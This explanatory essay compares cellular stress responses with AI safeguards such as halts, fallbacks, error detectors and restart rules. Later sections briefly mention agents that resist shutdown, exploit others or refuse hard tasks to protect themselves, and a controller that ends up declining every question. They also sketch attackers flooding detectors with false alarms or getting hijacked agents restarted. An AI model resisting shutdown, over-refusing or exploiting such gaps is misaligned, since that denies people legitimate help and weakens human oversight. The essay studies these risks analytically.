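| Waymo car at a dark signal | Uncertainty about crossing | A remote reply or a recovery crew | A car in the road |
| Fallback to Opus 4.8 | A topic classifier | An unflagged prompt | A weaker answer |
| Control Room halt | A monitor or a member of staff | Renewed permission to run | An unfinished job |

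Most of the machine steps are reversible, like the cell's slowdown, but several need outside help to end. A spore can wake without a signal from any other cell, whereas the waiting cars needed a reply from a team that the same emergency had overloaded. Letting a stopped system detect for itself that conditions have improved would avoid that bottleneck, but it would also let a faulty system restart itself. When OpenAI halts a model for misbehaving, the halt is meant to last until someone else permits a restart.

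Because some starving bacteria delay forming spores, the whole population rarely goes dormant at once. Waymo's cars, by contrast, ran the same software and met the same dark traffic signals within a few hours, so they were bound to need help at about the same time. An operator could limit how many cars wait on one street, or send some home early, as Waymo tried to do before the November storm.

Apoptosis is the only step in the table that the system itself can't survive, but the dying cell breaks up tidily into small packages that other cells engulf. On the night of the power cut, Waymo couldn't clear its stopped cars fast enough, so firefighters and police officers cleared some of them. An operator that relies on stopping as its last resort needs enough people nearby to move all the cars that might stop at the same time.

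## Where does the comparison between cells and AI systems break down?

Most differences between cells and AI systems can be ignored. A difference invalidates the comparison only if the reason a mechanism works in cells doesn't apply to AI systems. If the mechanism could still work in an AI system under narrower conditions, the difference only limits the comparison to those conditions.

By that test, the most damaging objection is that giving a wrong answer has no effect on the model. Three other objections limit the comparison: cells evolved to handle familiar stresses, copies of a model lack variety, and stress responses go wrong in disease.

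### Stresses that evolution never met

Cells evolved their stress responses under conditions that recurred over many generations, such as heat and starvation. An AI system can encounter conditions with no precedent, so a design copied from cells might work only for problems that have occurred before.

Experiments on bacteria support this worry. In *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria*, Price, Deutschbauer and colleagues (2013) grew thousands of mutants of *Shewanella oneidensis*, each with one gene disrupted. A mutant grows more slowly than the others if its disrupted gene is important in those conditions, and faster if the gene is a burden. In the laboratory, 798 genes, about 24% of those measured, were a burden in at least one group of conditions, and 421 of these were important in another. The bacteria showed no significant tendency to turn genes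 down in conditions where those genes were a burden. When exposed to copper, they turned down 12 of the 22 genes that were important under copper stress but not without it.

Price and colleagues blame indirect control for the mismatch between when genes are expressed and when they are needed. Only about 4% of a typical bacterium's proteins are transcription factors, so most genes have to respond to signals that have little to do with their function, such as growth rate. In the wild, such a signal may coincide with the need for the gene often enough to be useful, but in a flask it may no longer do so. *Nonoptimal Gene Expression Creates Latent Potential for Antibiotic Resistance* describes a similar mismatch under antibiotics, where many mutations make bacteria resistant just by changing how much of a protein they make. The original amount was therefore not the best one for surviving the drug.

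Direct control should hold up better in new environments. The genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose respond to lactose itself, so they work wherever lactose is present. If Hsf1 responds to damaged proteins through Hsp70, it should also react to causes of damage that yeast has never encountered.

One test uses AZC, a false amino acid that is toxic because cells build it into their proteins by mistake (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, *Chemical-Genetic Interactions with the Proline Analog L-Azetidine-2-Carboxylic Acid in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*). *Cytoplasmic protein misfolding titrates Hsp70 to activate nuclear Hsf1* reports that AZC activated Hsf1 within 30 minutes without any heat. Msn2 and Msn4, which control yeast's general stress response, took an hour. The size of the effect is less certain. Dyer and colleagues saw only a modest rise in the cell's own chaperone genes, but in an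 earlier experiment that used a high dose for five hours, cited in *Tolerance to nascent protein misfolding stress requires fine-tuning of the cAMP/PKA pathway*, AZC switched on Hsf1's genes but not the general stress response.

AZC isn't a perfect test, because lily of the valley and some other plants make it, and wild yeast may have met it. Geiler-Samerotte, Dion and colleagues (2011) ran a better one in *Misfolded proteins impose a dosage-dependent fitness cost*. They made yeast produce properly folded and misfolded versions of yellow fluorescent protein, which engineers derived from a jellyfish protein. No ancestor of yeast can have adapted to the misfolded versions, but these still led the yeast to make more of the chaperones that bind them, again without a wider stress response.

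The sensor also does not respond to some harmless abnormalities. In *Mutation-induced filaments of folded proteins are inert and non-toxic* (2025), researchers altered enzymes to stick together in long filaments while remaining folded. Yeast's quality-control machinery did not recognise the filaments, and cells containing them grew as well as cells with the normal enzyme.

This objection limits the comparison but doesn't defeat it. It applies most to signals that only tend to accompany trouble, such as an out-of-distribution score, and much less to direct signs of trouble, such as a failed software test. But new damage is harder to repair than to detect. Extra chaperones help with an unfamiliar poison only if the poison unfolds proteins in a way that chaperones can fix.

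### A wrong answer costs the model nothing

A buildup of misfolded proteins harms the cell, whereas giving the wrong date for a battle leaves a language model unchanged. The error may stay in the conversation, where the model can build on it, but it doesn't use up anything the model needs.

This difference matters because harm to the cell is what allowed evolution to build the sensor. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues found that misfolded fluorescent protein slowed yeast's growth by up to 3.2%, even when it was less than 0.1% of the cell's protein. The cells had no use for the protein, so the loss of its function can't explain the cost. If one strain grows 3.2% more slowly than another, then after the faster strain has doubled *n* times, the ratio of slow to fast cells has shrunk by a factor of

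$$2^{-0.032\,n}$$

That halves the ratio of the slower strain to the faster one in about 31 doublings, or roughly two days for yeast that divides every 90 minutes. Evolution can act on much smaller differences in growth rate.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that misfolded proteins are usually toxic in this way. *Collateral fitness effects of mutation are not commonly caused by protein misfolding* describes a test of about 2,000 variants of yellow fluorescent protein in yeast and a reanalysis of seven similar data sets. The harm a variant did was not correlated with the predicted instability of its fold, and some variants known to misfold did no measurable harm. But when cells needed the protein, unstable variants did slow their growth. Goff, Tsou and colleagues (2026) report in *Environmental and mutational modulation of collateral fitness effects informs their mechanisms* that the frequency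 of mutations with harmful side effects varied a hundredfold among four proteins they had studied.

The cell therefore probably suffers mainly from losing proteins it needs. That still gives evolution a reason to favour a sensor, but it also shows that what triggers the sensor is separate from what harms the cell. Hsf1 responds when something occupies Hsp70, as the harmless decoy did. A model has no equivalent part that its errors occupy.

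Errors might still leave some other trace inside a model. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) looks for one in attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next. Liu and colleagues had some success with a similar approach when they trained probes on unsolvable mathematics problems.

But some errors seem to produce no internal signal that a detector can use. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that come from a model's real associations with a subject from those that have no connection to it. If a model gives Paris, where Marie Curie worked, as her birthplace, it has probably recalled something true about her and used it wrongly. Its internal activity is then much like its activity when it recalls the right answer. For such errors in LLaMA models, detectors based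 on internal signals had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models sometimes give false answers with high certainty even when other tests show that they have the correct knowledge.

This rules out the version of the comparison in which a model registers its mistakes simply by making them. The comparison can still hold if designers build in a link between making an error and registering it. The backlog of failed checks described earlier provides that link, because each error uses up some of the capacity for dealing with errors. But it works only where someone or something outside the model can recognise the error.

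### Giving a machine something to protect

A more ambitious answer is to make the machine vulnerable, so that its own mistakes affect it. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, takes the idea from interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal state. The agent would track variables such as its energy supply, temperature or uncertainty, each with a range in which it should stay. Leaving the range would reduce the agent's reward:

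$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c(v)$$

Here *v* is the list of internal variables, *c* is a penalty that grows as they leave their ranges, and λ is the penalty's weight. A second part of the design predicts how the variables will change, so that the agent can become careful before anything goes wrong. A third part steers the agent's exploration towards actions that help it learn about itself as well as its surroundings.

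One example is an assistant for people with dementia. Its variables would include an estimate of the user's confusion, based on slow replies, repetition and mistakes. If the assistant predicted growing confusion, it would simplify its instructions, slow down or postpone the task.

Candia-Rivera's paper is a review and contains no experiments. It cites studies in which signals from the heart influence the decisions of people and animals, but uses them only as motivation. It proposes a clear test, comparing the full design with versions that have only one or two of the three parts. If the idea is right, the full design should do better than all of them on tasks that combine disturbances, changing conditions and exploration.

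A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty in Candia-Rivera's reward formula, although the paper suggests that the formula may stop success at a task from compensating for serious internal trouble. Suppose the penalty *c* is 0.6 and its weight λ is 2, so the formula subtracts 1.2 from the reward. A task worth 1 then yields −0.2, so the agent does better by doing nothing, but a task worth 2 yields 0.8, and the agent goes ahead despite the trouble. Preventing this would require the hard limits that the paper also describes.

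A bigger problem is that an internal variable helps only if wrong answers change it. A robot can keep its battery charged while misidentifying everything it sees. The dementia assistant's measure of confusion is more relevant, but another model estimates it, and that estimate may fail when a new user behaves unlike those in the training data.

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) comes closest to an experimental test. In it, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits that could also alter its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. Every 100 images, the network tested the change associated with the digit it predicted. One simulated copy trained on the last 100 labelled images at the new rate and another at the old rate, and the network adopted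 the new rate if it gave better accuracy.

The team then created concept drift by swapping the labels of two digits so that, for example, every 0 was labeled as a 9. When swaps came about every 100 images, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. With few or no swaps, the vulnerable network did slightly worse. Results were similar on a set of clothing images.

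It isn't clear that vulnerability caused the improvement. In the published pseudocode, the change to the learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not the actual digit. A misread digit therefore has the effect assigned to the predicted one, and the network adopts the change only after a test on labelled data. Comparing this network with one that randomly chooses whether to raise or lower the rate, then runs the same test, would settle the matter. Man and colleagues compared theirs only with a constant rate and a randomly wandering one. The learning rate also rose during stormy periods and hardly fell in calm ones, much like the stress variable in Tiwari's agent.

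Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that an agent vulnerable to death would have to learn how the world works, and would come to protect others because its own future options depend on them. This is still a hypothesis, which they propose to study with agents that learn by trial and error. However, an agent that can gain from helping others can sometimes gain more from using them, and one that works to stay alive has a reason to avoid being switched off. Candia-Rivera lists similar risks, including agents that refuse difficult tasks to protect their own stability or improve their internal measures at the user's expense.

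### Persister cells and identical copies

A dose of antibiotic that kills nearly every bacterium in a culture often leaves a few survivors, called persisters, which have the same genes as the rest. Once the drug is gone, they grow again, and their descendants are as vulnerable to it as the original culture was.

The usual explanation is that persisters were dormant when the drug arrived. *Slow Protein Fluctuations Explain the Emergence of Growth Phenotypes and Persistence* traces this explanation to a landmark 2004 study of single *E. coli* cells, which found that the survivors had been growing slowly or not at all. The study proposed that cells switch at random between the normal and the persister state. But it used a mutant that, according to *Phenotypic heterogeneity in persisters*, produced about a thousand times as many persisters as ordinary bacteria.

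In *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival*, Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) have since watched more than a million cells, mostly of an ordinary strain. In one set of experiments, they exposed about 380,000 cells from a growing culture to ampicillin for six hours. Six survived and multiplied, and all six had been dividing before the drug arrived, at about the same rate as the cells that died. Some stopped growing under the drug, while others kept dividing in odd, rounded shapes. But when the culture had previously run out of food, most of the ampicillin survivors were dormant cells. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, every survivor whose history the team could trace had been growing.

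Whatever the mechanism, a varied population can survive an event that would wipe out a uniform one. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and it has a price, because persisters of the slow-growing kind multiply less in good times, as Patra and Klumpp (2013), in *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence*, point out. A simple model shows how large the bet should be. Suppose a share *p* of the cells is dormant in each period. With probability *q* a drug kills all the others, and otherwise the others multiply by a large factor *G*. The long-run growth rate is then approximately

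$$(1-q)\,\log\big[(1-p)\,G\big] + q\,\log p$$

This is highest when *p* equals *q*. If the drug comes once in a hundred periods, about 1% of the cells should be dormant. If no cells are dormant, the first dose kills them all.

A thousand copies of one AI model don't hedge in this way. Random sampling may make them word their answers differently, but they have the same parameters and usually the same thresholds for stopping. An input that causes an error in one copy will tend to cause errors in the others.

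Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with yes-or-no outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between each pair. If several forecasters have errors of the same size, with no overall bias and a correlation ρ between each pair, averaging *n* of them multiplies the typical error by

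$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a ρ of 0.78, averaging three models reduces the error by about 8%. Three independent ones would reduce it by 42%.

But these correlations exaggerate the problem. The study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who correctly give a 50% chance of heads for each toss of a fair coin will have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any blind spot. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can look too alike merely because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. How much agreement is excessive depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. People who want varied models can also find them, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases.

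Designers could therefore deliberately copy some of the bacteria's variation. Yeast is a good model for this, because *Hsf1 Phosphorylation Generates Cell-to-Cell Variation in Hsp90 Levels and Promotes Phenotypic Plasticity* links differences between genetically identical cells to the phosphate groups that set Hsf1's gain. Designers could similarly give copies of a model different thresholds so that they don't all stop at once. But different thresholds wouldn't correct an error that all the copies share, since every copy would still classify the sheep as a dog with the same confidence.

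Bacteria also have a lower standard of success, since six survivors out of 380,000 are enough to start again. An operator can easily restart a lost copy of a model, but a hospital can't accept a system that gets only six diagnoses right out of 380,000. The comparison therefore applies only where individual failures do little harm, or where the variety prevents failures instead of just leaving survivors.

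### Alarms that stay on, and tumours that use them

A graded, self-limiting response is not necessarily safe, because in cells such responses can themselves contribute to disease. The integrated stress response is active in many chronic illnesses, including lung fibrosis, in which scar tissue replaces healthy lung, but this could simply mean that sick cells are stressed. To test whether the response also does harm, researchers have treated mice with ISRIB, a drug that keeps eIF2B working even when eIF2-alpha is phosphorylated. According to *The Janus framework of the integrated stress response*, ISRIB reduced the scarring and helped the cells lining the lungs keep their specialised form, so the response was contributing to the disease in these mice. Whether it starts such diseases or only keeps them going is unresolved.

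A long response isn't necessarily harmful. The same review describes muscle stem cells that keep protein production low for long periods to stay in reserve. Without the phosphate, they become active too early. The review proposes that a harmful chronic response may continue after the stress has gone, or react more strongly to the next stress. Batjargal and colleagues instead found that after a few hours of stress, leftover GADD34 weakened the next response.

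The machine equivalent is permanent over-caution, which a simple controller can produce. Suppose a system raises its confidence threshold after each wrong answer, lowers it after each right one, and gets feedback only on the questions it answers. After enough errors, the threshold exceeds every confidence score and the system declines every question. With no right answers to lower the threshold, it keeps declining questions even if conditions return to normal. The rule of Gibbs and Candès avoids this problem because it assumes that the true value arrives after every prediction, however wide the prediction set was.

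People can also set off an alarm deliberately. *Modulation of Heat Shock Transcription Factor 1 as a Therapeutic Target* describes HSF1A, a small molecule that activates human Hsf1 and raises levels of the chaperone Hsp70 in human cells without a heat shock. Its discoverers hoped the extra chaperones might help against neurodegenerative disease. An attacker could similarly trigger an AI system's detector by sending harmless but unusual inputs. Enough false alarms would leave human reviewers with a growing backlog, even if the system never gave a wrong answer.

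In cancer, the protective response works normally, but it protects tumour cells. Fulda, Gorman and colleagues (2010), in *Cellular Stress Responses*, report that the heat shock response makes cells more resistant to various anticancer drugs, and that Hsp70 and a smaller chaperone, Hsp27, can block apoptosis. In the clearest experiment, Chengkai Dai, Susan Lindquist and colleagues (2007) showed that removing Hsf1 protected mice from tumours caused by mutations in RAS or p53, two genes often altered in human cancers. The Janus review describes how cancer cells short of oxygen and nutrients also exploit the integrated stress response, using it to make more MET, a protein that helps them invade other tissue.

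A comparable failure in software would be a recovery system that restarts any crashed agent, including one an attacker has taken over. Restart rules usually respond to whether a program is running, just as Hsf1 responds to whether Hsp70 is free, and neither signal indicates whether the thing being rescued should survive. These failures restrict the comparison but also extend it, because a machine built on the same principles could fail in the same ways.
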